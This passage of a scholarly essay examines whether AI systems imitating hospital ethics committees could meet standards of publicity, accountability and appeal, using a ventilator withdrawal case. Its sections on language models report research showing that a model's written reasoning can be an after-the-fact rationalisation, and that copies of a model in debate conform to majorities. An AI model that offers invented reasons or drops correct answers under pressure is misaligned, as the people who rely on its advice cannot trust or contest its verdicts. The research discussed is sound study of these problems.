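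Daniels and Sabin's framework, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. Publicity requires decision-makers to make their decisions and reasons public. Relevance requires reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains that fair-minded people seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. They may still disagree about how much weight to give each reason. Revision and appeal allows people to challenge a decision and decision-makers to change it in response. Enforcement requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that the other three conditions are met. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the framework assumes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

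The dispute over the ventilator is about whether treatment is worthwhile, not who should get a scarce resource, so Daniels and Sabin's framework does not automatically apply. It still fits well, because someone will lose and no agreed principle settles the dispute.

The father's chance of waking is clearly a relevant reason. So are his religious beliefs, since a member who does not share them can agree that they bear on how doctors should treat him. A member's own conviction that life without consciousness has no value is less clearly relevant, because the daughter could reasonably reject it as a basis for deciding about her father. Irritation with the daughter is plainly irrelevant. A shortage of intensive care beds could be relevant, but it does not bear on the clinicians' question, which was whether ventilation was futile. If the committee gave weight to the shortage, it would have to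 say so and apply the same rule to other patients.

The committee only partly meets the publicity condition. The daughter and the physician hear its reasons, but other families cannot read the note in the chart, so they cannot tell whether the committee treats similar cases alike. The hospital must keep the chart confidential, but it could publish its policy on futile treatment and anonymised summaries of past cases.

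### A verdict without reasons

The simplest imitation system returns only a verdict. The daughter would learn only that the program had recommended withdrawal, so the system would fail the publicity condition, and nobody could tell whether it met the relevance condition. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, discuss programs of roughly this kind, which learn from case descriptions that ethicists have labelled as permissible or problematic. They object to both the opacity and the authority of such programs.

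They illustrate the opacity objection with a case from their own experience. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs in hospital. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses. The hospital's ethicist agreed that overriding a patient's refusal is sometimes right, especially when a single dose would save the patient's life. But staff would have had to force these drugs on him twice a day indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. The nurses could then explain to his family how his case differed from those in which force is justified.

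A program might also have recommended respecting his refusal. The nurses could have inferred that it gave his autonomy more weight than his health, but not why. Some proposed systems would display the weight they assign to each value, or the rule they applied. Byrnes and Robinson argue that this still doesn't explain the recommendation. Saying that autonomy outweighed health is like saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

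The comparison goes a little too far, because a display of weights can reveal a mistake that a final score would hide. The daughter might see that a system had given her father's faith no weight. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) see a further benefit for committees, whose members can explain why a patient's welfare should count for more if they think a system has given it too little weight. The members still have to supply the reason themselves, as Byrnes and Robinson's objection implies.

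The objection to giving the program authority is a dilemma. If staff may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking it. If they must follow it, nobody can stop its mistakes, which might come from a gap in the training data or a typing error in the case description. A hospital could employ ethicists to check each recommendation, but they would have to review the cases themselves, which would defeat the purpose of buying a cheaper substitute.

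Clinicians are also free to ignore a human ethicist. Byrnes and Robinson reply that the ethicist gives reasons, which puts pressure on clinicians to answer them, and that she can respond to their answers. Clinicians can easily dismiss a program's verdict by saying that they know more about the patient than they typed in. With an ethicist, they can supply whatever she is missing and reach a shared decision.

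Advice that a doctor is free to ignore can be useful even without reasons. An undecided doctor should give some weight to an adviser who is usually right, and an unexpected verdict might make her look at the case again. But she needs grounds for thinking the adviser is usually right, and a track record is hard to establish in ethics. She therefore needs reasons from an ethics program more than she does from one that reads X-rays.

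The chair of a research ethics committee, writing in The Conversation, suggests that AI could read long protocols, identify problems and recommend solutions, while people decide whether to approve the study. The AI's mistakes would then not be binding, but this arrangement works only if the people have something to assess besides the AI's recommendation.

### Generated reasons

Language models can supply reasons on request. Byrnes and Robinson consider a hybrid in which one program produces the verdict and a language model explains it. They compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean section because he wants to play golf, then searches the internet for respectable reasons. Those reasons may be good, but they did not cause his recommendation. The language model would likewise explain why someone might give that verdict, not why the first program gave it.

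This is convincing for the hybrid. But if a single model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, it generates the verdict from text that includes that reasoning, so the reasoning may affect the verdict. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and describe it as faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from question to answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. On the second route, the reasoning can look plausible without having contributed to the answer.

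One common test is to put a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that found such models were still more faithful than models without that training, but the research used only hints that invited the model to agree with someone, on a standard multiple-choice test.

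A referral to an ethics committee can easily contain a hint of this kind. If the physician writes that the team considers further ventilation futile, a system might adopt that view and then write several paragraphs about dignity and the patient's interests. The daughter would argue against those paragraphs, even though the system had based its conclusion on the physician's statement.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, although models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. EthicsLLM, the model inside Mirror, answered ethics questions more accurately when it did not reason first, so there is little basis for assuming that its reasons produce its verdicts.

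An experiment is needed to find out whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict, because reading them more carefully would not settle the question. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a perfectly consistent chain of reasoning might be an explanation after the fact. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers alter the factors that the model called decisive and check whether it then behaves as its reasoning implies. If a system said that the father's faith was decisive, the hospital could delete his faith from the description and run the case again. An unchanged verdict would suggest that his faith had not been decisive. The hospital could repeat this fifty times with different details, which it could never do with a committee.

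### Debate among copies of a model

To get something closer to a discussion, a designer can have several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. Mirror's simulated experts do not do this. Copies often agree more after a debate, but the reason may be the arguments they read, a tendency to follow the majority, or simply being asked again.

Hao, Wu and colleagues separated these explanations in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026). They gave five copies of GPT-4o thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Starting from its first answer, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The table shows what happened when a copy changed its answer alone or adopted another copy's answer under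 either of the other conditions.

| When the copy changed its answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The first row covers 37 per cent of all cases, so much of what looks like persuasion would have happened without any debate. In the second row, copies gave way to answers that came without arguments. Arguments made the difference only in the last row, where they introduced errors slightly more often than they corrected them.

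However, that row leaves out the copies that had already changed their answers. Hao and colleagues also compared how often copies with a wrong answer switched to an available right one with how often copies with a right answer abandoned it, adjusting for how many other copies had shared the first answer. The rates were 33 and 24 per cent when the copies saw only answers, and 40 and 32 per cent when they also saw reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made copies more likely to change their answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with letting each copy reconsider alone, sharing reasoning corrected 107 majority-vote answers across all the questions and made 107 others wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and the rates varied widely among the newer models that Hao and colleagues also tested.

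A model that goes along with a majority may still carry traces of the information behind its earlier answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four small models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without giving reasons. The models then switched to that answer in 8 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When a model switched, Ni and Zou searched its internal activity for signs of the unstated country, in this example Spain. In three of the four models, they found signs of that country clearly more often than signs of an unrelated one, and in the fourth they found them when they hid the model's earlier answer. They do not claim that the models privately believed the right answer, but unanimous copies of a model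 may agree less than they appear to.

Those studies used questions with correct answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 opinion questions from international surveys, which are closer to an ethics committee's work. The committees consisted of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6. The models strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the committee, when told to seek common ground, and in 10 to 19 per cent when told to test each position hard. Yet a model's last answer was the same as its first in over 90 per cent of comparisons.

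The debates changed some of the models' reasons. In one debate, two models rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. After one argued that university is not a fundamental right, the other rewrote its reasons to agree but kept its answer. Keeping the same answer is not necessarily a failure, since people also improve their arguments without changing their conclusions, and the models often agreed from the start. Still, a hospital that used such a panel could make it look harmonious or divided by changing one line of the instructions, with little effect on the models' final answers.

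There is less evidence on moral cases. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models agreed on most dilemmas before any debate, and some models changed their verdicts more readily than others. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared the judgements six models made alone with those they made in groups of two or three. On dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, all six judged the harm more acceptable in a group. Human groups show a similar shift because they become more sensitive to outcomes. The model groups became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people. A panel of models may therefore move in the same direction as a human committee for different reasons.

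### How real committees deliberate

Committee members may not know why they reached their verdict either. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues note that people often have strong moral intuitions without being sure where they come from. A committee's written reasons might therefore be as much a rationalisation as the obstetrician's.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the minutes of English research ethics committees that had reviewed the same studies. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. They raised 130 different concerns, but only eight were raised by more than half the committees. Nine committees asked for changes or more information and six rejected the study, but the reasons were not clear from the minutes. Across three such exercises, only one of the 47 reviews consisted mostly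 of concerns shared by more than half the committees. The recorded discussions were therefore a poor guide to the committees' decisions.

For *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, Morton (2021) observed English committees considering 17 applications. Members used official principles, but they also relied on gut feeling, on imagining themselves as participants and on whether they trusted the researcher. One member told Morton the committee had "fed her the lines", meaning it had prompted a researcher to say what the law required. Morton concludes that procedural documents help make decisions appear rational and neutral. In her view, members move back and forth between principles and their reactions to the case until the two fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. She does not regard intuition as a fault in itself, but warns that unexamined intuitions can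 carry prejudice.

Conformity is a problem for human committees too, because some members have more influence than others. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* reports that a few members often dominate discussions because of their authority, expertise or personality. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, some members described the chair as quite influential.

Yet committees can respond to arguments. In one exercise that Trace and Kolstoe analysed, twelve committees reviewed a trial involving premature babies without knowing that anyone would compare them, and the researchers could reply to their concerns. Nine committees objected to the information sheet's statement about the benefits of taking part, and eight of them accepted new wording. Three committees rejected the trial because it would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out. Morton watched a committee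 discuss whether a heart study should include people who could not consent. A researcher argued that leaving them out would bias the results, and a member who worked in learning disability wanted to encourage inclusion. The committee came to support including them, despite flaws in the consent documents.

These studies cover only research committees. They weaken Byrnes and Robinson's contrast between a human who can explain her advice and a machine that cannot, because the human's explanation may not give her real reasons. But much of the value Byrnes and Robinson see in an ethicist comes from her conversation with the clinicians. She learns facts from them and answers their objections, which she can do even if her first reaction was a hunch.

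### Which reasons legitimacy needs

A reason justifies a verdict if it shows that the verdict is right or at least defensible. It caused the verdict if, other things being equal, the decision-maker would have decided differently without it. The obstetrician's medical reasons might justify the operation even though he recommended it because of golf. How much each kind of reason matters depends on what makes a decision legitimate.

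On Raz's view, an authority has to help people act on reasons they already have, so a reliable system would not strictly need to explain what caused its advice or to justify it. Knowing the causes still helps people judge when the system will be reliable. For example, a system that follows the physician's opinion will do well while the physicians are good, but it won't help when one of them is wrong. Justifying reasons let a doctor check the advice herself, which is useful when the system has no track record.

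On views that base legitimacy on how a decision was made, a verdict given in return for a bribe is illegitimate even if the letter explaining it is sound. But no institution could require its members to identify every cause of their opinions. Research boards instead exclude some improper causes in advance by barring members with a conflict of interest from the review. A hospital could similarly keep a family's insurance status out of the file it gives an AI system, although the system might infer it from the family's address.

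Accountability for reasonableness requires more than justifying reasons. Its publicity and relevance conditions concern the reasons that decision-makers give, but its revision condition requires them to be willing to reconsider if those reasons fail, even if they did not start from them. Suppose the committee tells the daughter that it recommended withdrawal because her father had said he would not want to live on machines, and she proves that he was talking about someone else. If the verdict never depended on that remark, disproving it will change nothing, and the committee will find another reason. With an AI system, the hospital can correct the fact and run the case again. If the verdict stays the same and a new justification appears each time, the daughter cannot contest the verdict by disproving the reasons she is given.

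## Professional accountability

Suppose in the ventilator case the second examination changed nothing, the physician withdrew the ventilator, and the man died. His daughter learns that he was still under sedation when both neurologists examined him, and that nobody on the committee had asked about it. She wants someone to answer for the committee's advice.

### Who answers for a clinical committee's advice

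In most US states, no law requires members of a hospital ethics committee to answer questions about their advice. Hoffmann and Tarzian's *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees* identifies Maryland as the only state with rules on both membership and procedure. A Maryland committee must include a physician, a nurse, a social worker and the hospital's chief executive or a delegate. It must also consult the family and explain the basis of its advice to them. The paper's latest sources date from 2005, so some statutes may have changed. In other states, members are accountable mainly through their other occupations. A nurse on the committee could lose her nursing licence for serious misconduct, but a community member has no such licence. The hospital can also choose to replace a member.

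The main professional body in the field is the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH). Under its *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014), consultants should deal with conflicts of interest by avoiding the case, stepping aside or disclosing the conflict. One of its examples, which could easily arise here, is a consultant who also directs an intensive care unit and may feel pressure to shorten patients' stays. Another is a consultant who works for the hospital and hesitates to contradict a powerful colleague. The code also commits consultants to peer review, but it contains no complaints procedure and no penalties, so no one would have to act even if the daughter proved that a member had broken it.

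She would need records to prove anything. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) calls for policies on accountability and on documenting each consultation in the patient's medical record. She would learn from the note in her father's chart what the committee recommended and why, but probably not whether anyone had mentioned sedation. The committee's minutes might include that, but in some states, laws that shield hospitals' internal reviews may also keep the minutes out of court, and Maryland makes the proceedings confidential outright.

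Suing is her most forceful option, but such suits are rare and have seldom succeeded. In *Gilgunn v. Massachusetts General Hospital*, the chair of the hospital's ethics committee had endorsed a do-not-resuscitate order without consulting the patient's daughter, who had already objected. A physician weaned the patient off the respirator, and the patient died. The daughter sued the hospital and the chair, and in 1995 the jury sided with the hospital and its physicians. In the 1980s Elizabeth Bouvia, a competent patient, won a ruling against doctors who were tube-feeding her against her wishes with an ethics committee's agreement. She then sued the committee's members for damages but decided not to pursue them. The other suits that Hoffmann and Tarzian describe were settled or dismissed, and in none did a court order a committee member to pay.

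Some states outside New Jersey make such a suit harder still, with statutes that grant immunity like that in *Quinlan*. Maryland protects members who give advice in good faith, and Arizona, Hawaii and Montana grant immunity to members or to clinicians who rely on their advice. Such immunity may make it easier to find volunteers, but it removes the strongest sanction. In North Carolina, a psychologist can even lose her licence for failing to answer a hospital ethics committee promptly and honestly.

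The hospital itself answers to its accreditor, the Joint Commission. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* quotes the commission's ethics rule, which still requires only a process that lets staff, patients and families "address ethical issues or issues prone to conflict". The daughter's hospital had such a process, so bad advice alone would not put its accreditation at risk under this rule.

### Oversight of research committees

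Research ethics committees also have regulators. In the United States, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversee about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs), registered by about 1,800 organisations. Inspectors can visit a board to check whether it follows federal rules, including those on members with conflicts of interest and on recording votes. Sanctions for breaking the rules include losing the use of expedited review.

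US regulators rarely inspect review boards. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Office for Human Research Protections aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need 450 years to visit every organisation once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. It later calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 a year, three times as many as it was doing at the time.

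The FDA had also inspected too few independent boards, which are not part of the institutions that conduct or sponsor research. These boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards the agency selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. OHRP reported in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements.

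Passing an inspection shows only that a board follows the regulations. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well IRB reviews protect the people in the studies, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. The agencies have since convened experts to discuss possible measures but have not adopted any. A researcher who thinks a board approved something dangerous can still complain to a regulator with the power to inspect it, while the daughter has no equivalent regulator to complain to.

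### The same chain with a machine in it

Suppose the hospital had replaced its committee with an AI system that imitated it. If the physician had typed in the case without mentioning the sedation, the system would have recommended withdrawing the ventilator.

The physician is the easiest person to hold to account because she withdrew treatment, the software's advice did not bind her, and she has a licence. The daughter can demand an explanation, complain to the physician's licensing board or sue her. The physician may also have less legal protection than she would with a human committee's advice. Arizona's law on decisions for incapacitated patients defines an ethics committee as a standing committee "appointed or elected to render advice". Software does not fit that definition, so if courts read the immunity statutes the same way, a doctor who relied on it would not be immune.

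A doctor who rejects an AI tool's recommendation may never have to explain why. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), the bioethicist Craig Klugman says that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has written a note in the chart, and less likely to challenge the doctor. He advises clinicians to consult such tools only where hospital policy allows it. Without a policy, the hospital may not know that its doctors are using them.

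The hospital in this example does know, because it installed the system. The daughter can ask why the hospital chose this product, how it tested the product and why nobody checked the case description. The accreditor can ask about the process, though the wording quoted above does not require people to run that process.

The developer is harder to hold accountable, since the daughter has no contract with it and may not know its name. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers both the developer and the hospital, and a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its committee's files would have both modified and used the system.

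The rule does not determine who pays, because defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The developer could argue that the physician's omission caused the death, and the physician could argue that a competent adviser would have asked about sedation. Both arguments are reasonable, and the daughter would have to pay a lawyer to contest them.

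### The responsibility gap

An AI system could give terrible advice even if the physician entered every fact correctly, the hospital tested the system carefully, and the developer followed good practice. Each would then have a good excuse, and no one would be to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

A machine's manufacturer or operator is usually held responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that neither can predict the future behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sets out a version of the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument by elimination, which holds that responsibility must lie with the developers, the user or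 the machine. If the developers and the user cannot control what the machine does, and blaming a machine makes no sense, then nobody can be held responsible.

People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict exactly how it will turn out. The chair of an institutional review board cannot predict how a new member will judge a particular study, but she knows that an inexperienced member should not review one alone. Similarly, a hospital that cannot predict an AI system's verdict in a particular case can still foresee that a system that never sees the patient will sometimes lack an important fact.

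The argument also applies to human organisations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies have long produced harm for which no individual was clearly to blame. They cite earlier work that calls this "the problem of many hands", and think AI makes it worse because it is opaque and involves more people.

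A committee can produce such a gap by voting. Suppose three members agree to recommend withdrawal only if the father has no prospect of waking and would not have wanted to live on a ventilator. They vote on each question separately.

| | No prospect of waking | Would not have wanted it | Supports withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
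| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers yes to both questions, so the committee recommends withdrawal, although two of its three members oppose it. Those two can truthfully tell the daughter that they disagreed, and the first member can say that he had only one vote in three. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls this kind of case a discursive dilemma and cites a theorem about it by Braham and van Hees. If such a procedure leaves no gap and does not divide responsibility for different parts of the decision among different people, one person must be deciding alone, as in a hospital with a single ethicist.

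### Assigning responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that a responsibility gap appears only if people let it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes two forms of this reply. One is that designers should take responsibility for their creations before anything goes wrong. The other is that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it.

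*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason this could work. Prospective responsibility is the duty that comes with a role to guard against harm one's activities may cause others. Retrospective responsibility, for harm that has already happened, extends only as far as that earlier duty did. In the ventilator case, the hospital could have made the physician responsible for reporting any sedation, and a named ethicist responsible for checking every case description before the system received it. The daughter would then know whom to ask, even if no one could have predicted the verdict.

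How much assigning duties in advance achieves depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds: culpability, or deserving blame; moral accountability, the duty to explain one's actions to other people; public accountability, the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to the public; and active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and pursue shared goals. Assigning duties in advance deals well with active responsibility. It also settles who must give an explanation, but it cannot make an opaque system explainable.

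Making an ethicist responsible for the system's advice does not always identify someone who deserves blame. If she did everything her duty required and the advice was still bad, blaming her would be unfair. If the hospital gave her two hundred cases a week and no power to stop any of them, she would be a scapegoat. But the daughter can be compensated even if no one deserves blame, because a hospital can commit in advance to paying for the system's mistakes.

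*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* favours sharing responsibility among the people involved, partly because accepting the gap would imply that patients harmed by AI have no moral right to redress. Sharing responsibility helps only if each party's share is definite. Telling the daughter that the physician, the hospital and the developer are all somewhat responsible would bring back the problem of many hands.

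Others doubt that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. But an organisation can pay a fine, dismiss its director or lose its licence. An imitation system has nothing comparable to lose, so any penalty would fall on the people who own and run it.

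The people accountable for an AI system also have to remain in place. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps running after its owner is gone. The system or the world around it may then change, with nobody responsible for noticing. A hospital could be in this position if its software supplier went bankrupt and its doctors kept using the software.

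### The members whose verdicts trained the system

The committee's former members are also part of the chain of accountability. Suppose a retired chaplain took part in forty of the decisions used to train the system. She has never heard of the daughter's father, and she may not know that the system exists.

On the account of prospective responsibility above, she does not answer for the system's verdict, because she had no duty to supervise the system and no power to stop it. She also could not explain the verdict, because training mixed her forty judgements with thousands of other texts, and she had based those judgements on facts about other patients. A judge is in a similar position when a later court misapplies an old ruling of hers, except that the later judge cites the ruling and answers for relying on it.

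A professional may have some reason to act even when the behaviour at issue is another agent's. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) draws on the philosopher Goetze's account of vicarious responsibility, in which one agent is responsible for the behaviour of another. This responsibility rests on what he calls moral entanglement. Parents are strongly entangled with a misbehaving toddler, and citizens only weakly with the wrongs of their state. The stronger the entanglement, the stronger the obligation to step in and take accountability.

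The chaplain's entanglement is weak if the hospital used her files without asking. If she knows that the committee used to treat one group of patients unfairly, she ought to warn the hospital that the system may have learned to do the same. A current chair who selected the training files and recommended the system is much more entangled. He also had a duty to choose well, so he is responsible for the selection, but not for each verdict the system gives. The hospital cannot pass its responsibility to either of them by calling the output "the committee's judgement".

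### How accountable real committees are

Much of the professional accountability that an AI system would remove was already weak. Hoffmann and Tarzian conclude that US clinical committees operate with minimal oversight and without legal standards, even though several states have given them real power. In Texas, when doctors and patients disagree about life-sustaining treatment, the committee's decision is final unless the patient is transferred. In Alabama, a patient's physician and the hospital's ethics committee may together decide to withhold treatment from someone with no known relatives. Such laws set few or no requirements for members' competence.

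Courts have not set their own standards for ethics committees. Some have ignored a committee's recommendation, some have treated it as confirming the doctor's opinion, and at least one seems to have regarded committees as authorities on moral questions. Hoffmann and Tarzian suggest that courts should ask whether the members had training in ethics or law, whether anyone contributed values different from the staff's, and whether the committee heard the parties and gave reasons. Judges could ask similar questions about an AI system that imitates a committee.

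Fox and colleagues estimated from a national survey that US hospitals carried out 68,000 ethics consultations a year, 94 per cent more than in 2000. Over the same period, the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics consultation service fell from 28.0 to 19.1 per cent. Annas and Grodin find that ethics committees have had no measurable role in improving end-of-life care or reducing conflicts over it, though that may be partly because so little has been measured. At one Italian hospital, a quarter of the staff interviewed for *The VALUE Study* wanted audits or debriefings, which suggests that some users of these services would welcome more scrutiny.

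Ethics consultants' training has improved little. Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*, which reports on coverage of a 2007 survey, says that fewer than half of consultants had formal training and one in twenty had a certificate or graduate degree in bioethics. The later survey found their level of education unchanged. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, includes several studies that do not identify the consultants' training or credentials.

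Since 2018, consultants have been able to earn a certificate, the HEC-C, by documenting their experience and passing an examination. *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) put the number of US consultants at more than 27,000, of whom 779 had earned the certificate by June 2023. Ellen Fox, who led the national surveys, counted 1,010 people in the HEC-C directory in August 2026, which would be about 4 per cent of consultants if the total has not changed much.

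In *One Letter Apart*, Fox warns that another organisation now offers a certificate, the HCEC-C, that requires no initial practice hours. The only assessments identified for it are open-book course exams. Fox holds the older certificate, but the differences she lists come from the two organisations' published rules. No licensing board regulates who may use either title, so a family that reads the letters after a consultant's name has little way of knowing what they mean.

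A defender of imitation systems could conclude that critics hold machines to an invented standard. A hospital cannot reasonably reject a program for being unaudited if it has never evaluated its own committee, keeps the committee's minutes secret and cannot say what training the members have. If the program's record is open to inspection, the program may even be more accountable than the committee.

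A critic could reply that a committee's weak accountability does not excuse a program's. The daughter gains nothing from learning that a committee would not have been questioned either, and the obvious remedy for an unevaluated committee is to evaluate it. This objection is decisive if the hospital wants doctors or families to obey the verdict, because the committee's failings cannot give a machine the right to bind anyone. The defender has the stronger argument when the hospital is only choosing an adviser, since it then has to compare its existing committee with the program it could buy.

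## Appeal and reconsideration

By the time the daughter could complain or sue, her father was dead. An appeal might have helped him if she could have made it before the physician acted on the recommendation. She would have needed to know what the committee had relied on and to find a reviewer who was free to disagree with the committee.

### Wolf's case for due process

Due process means fair procedure before a decision that affects someone's rights. In *Ethics Committees and Due Process*, Susan Wolf (1991) argued that ethics committees owe it to patients, or to relatives who speak for them, and that most committees offered nothing like it. Wolf, then a lawyer at the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, answered three excuses: that committees were too new to be held to rules, that they only gave advice, and that they were good for patients anyway. Committees were no longer new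 by then, and in a national survey published in 1983, more than 30 per cent had listed making treatment decisions among their functions. Another survey from the early 1980s found that only 19 per cent let patients attend meetings.

Wolf begins by asking, as American courts do, how likely a safeguard is to prevent a mistaken loss of something the law protects. A committee can make mistakes about the medical facts, the patient's wishes and ethics. Only the patient or her representative has a direct stake in challenging the treating physician's account of the medical facts. Wolf would therefore let them read the records before the meeting, consult other health professionals and contest the facts in front of the committee. This safeguard might have mattered most in the ventilator case. If the daughter had read the chart with another doctor's help, she might have discovered that her father was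 still under sedation.

To prevent mistakes about the patient's wishes, Wolf wants the committee to hear directly from the patient or her representative rather than through the clinician on the other side of the dispute. Mistakes about ethics are harder to catch, so she would also let patients bring an adviser, such as an ethicist, a lawyer or a member of the clergy, and would make the committee put its conclusions and reasons in writing. If the patient objected, the committee would have to discuss them with her and re-examine them.

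To appeal or seek reconsideration, patients need to know that the committee exists, that it intends to take up their case and which procedures they can use. Wolf considered Maryland's statute the best available in 1991, but criticised it for not requiring committees to notify patients before considering their cases.

The weakest part of Wolf's plan is the re-examination, because the same people who signed the verdict would conduct it. She accepts that a committee inside a hospital can never be as independent as a court. She wants the courts to stay open to patients and to decide each dispute without deferring to the committee. That helps only families who can afford to go to court, and she herself notes that many cannot.

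### Whether procedure harms care

Wolf expected clinicians to complain that due process would turn patients and their carers into adversaries. She replies that the conflict exists whether or not anyone holds a hearing. Following the psychiatrist Jay Katz, she holds that doctors and patients will inevitably disagree because their values and perspectives differ. In their view, doctors long avoided this disagreement by not talking to patients, who felt abandoned as a result. A patient who is heard can oppose her doctor and still remain in his care.

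This reply is convincing about notice and hearings. In the ventilator case, a joint meeting had already cleared up one misunderstanding, and shutting the daughter out of the next one was unlikely to improve her relationship with the staff. The reply is less convincing about lawyers, since people who expect a lawyer to question them may say less. Wolf also dismisses the administrative burden as small and worth bearing, but delay can hurt the patient too. If further treatment causes pain and cannot help, each extra week of procedure prolongs that pain, so a hospital has to weigh each safeguard separately.

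### Pope on neutrality

Thaddeus Mason Pope, a professor of health law, thinks the need for fair procedure has grown. *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns* (Pope, 2014) describes how committees that began as mediators have become judges without changing their make-up. Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia and Tennessee give committees a role in treatment decisions for patients who have no relative or close friend available. In Maryland and Delaware, the committee can settle a disagreement between two children about a parent's care, and a doctor who follows its decision has legal protection.

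The members of these committees mostly work, directly or indirectly, for the hospital whose decision they are judging. Pope also thinks that committees typically lack sufficient diversity, training and resources, and sees a risk of corruption, bias, carelessness and arbitrariness. As a remedy, *Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* (Pope, 2009) proposes giving the power to settle disputes to a committee shared by several institutions, so that none of them controls the judgement of its own case. One of the four forms he describes is "quasi-appellate". He considers practical obstacles such as cost, liability and confidentiality, but thinks the main obstacle is that hospitals have little motive to change a system that serves their interests.

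Wolf had doubted that a joint committee would be independent, because health professionals employed by the cooperating hospitals would probably dominate it. Pope's chief concern is members' loyalty to one employer, which sharing a committee weakens. But five doctors from five hospitals may still see a dispute with a family in much the same way.

The hospital chooses the AI system, pays for it and can replace it, although the system may look more neutral than either kind of committee because it has no job to lose. If the training data came from the hospital's own committee, the system may also have learned any bias that the members' employment gave them.

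### The Texas procedure

Texas gives a hospital committee more power over treatment disputes than other states do. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to advance directives* (2023) rewrote the procedure, which now covers only patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. If the ventilator case arose there, the committee would review the physician's refusal to continue treatment, and the physician could not be a member. The daughter would get seven calendar days' notice of the meeting, up from 48 hours. She could bring close relatives and up to four other people, including a lawyer and a doctor, and could respond to the clinicians. She would also receive the records of her father's treatment since his admission, which should show whether he was under sedation.

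The members then deliberate without the family or the treating clinicians and give the family a written decision with reasons. If they side with the physician, the hospital must keep treating the patient for 25 days, up from 10 under the old law, while staff look for another doctor or hospital willing to take him. The daughter would have about 32 days from the first notice to the end of treatment, compared with 12 before. She could get more time if a tracheostomy or feeding tube would make another hospital more likely to accept her father.

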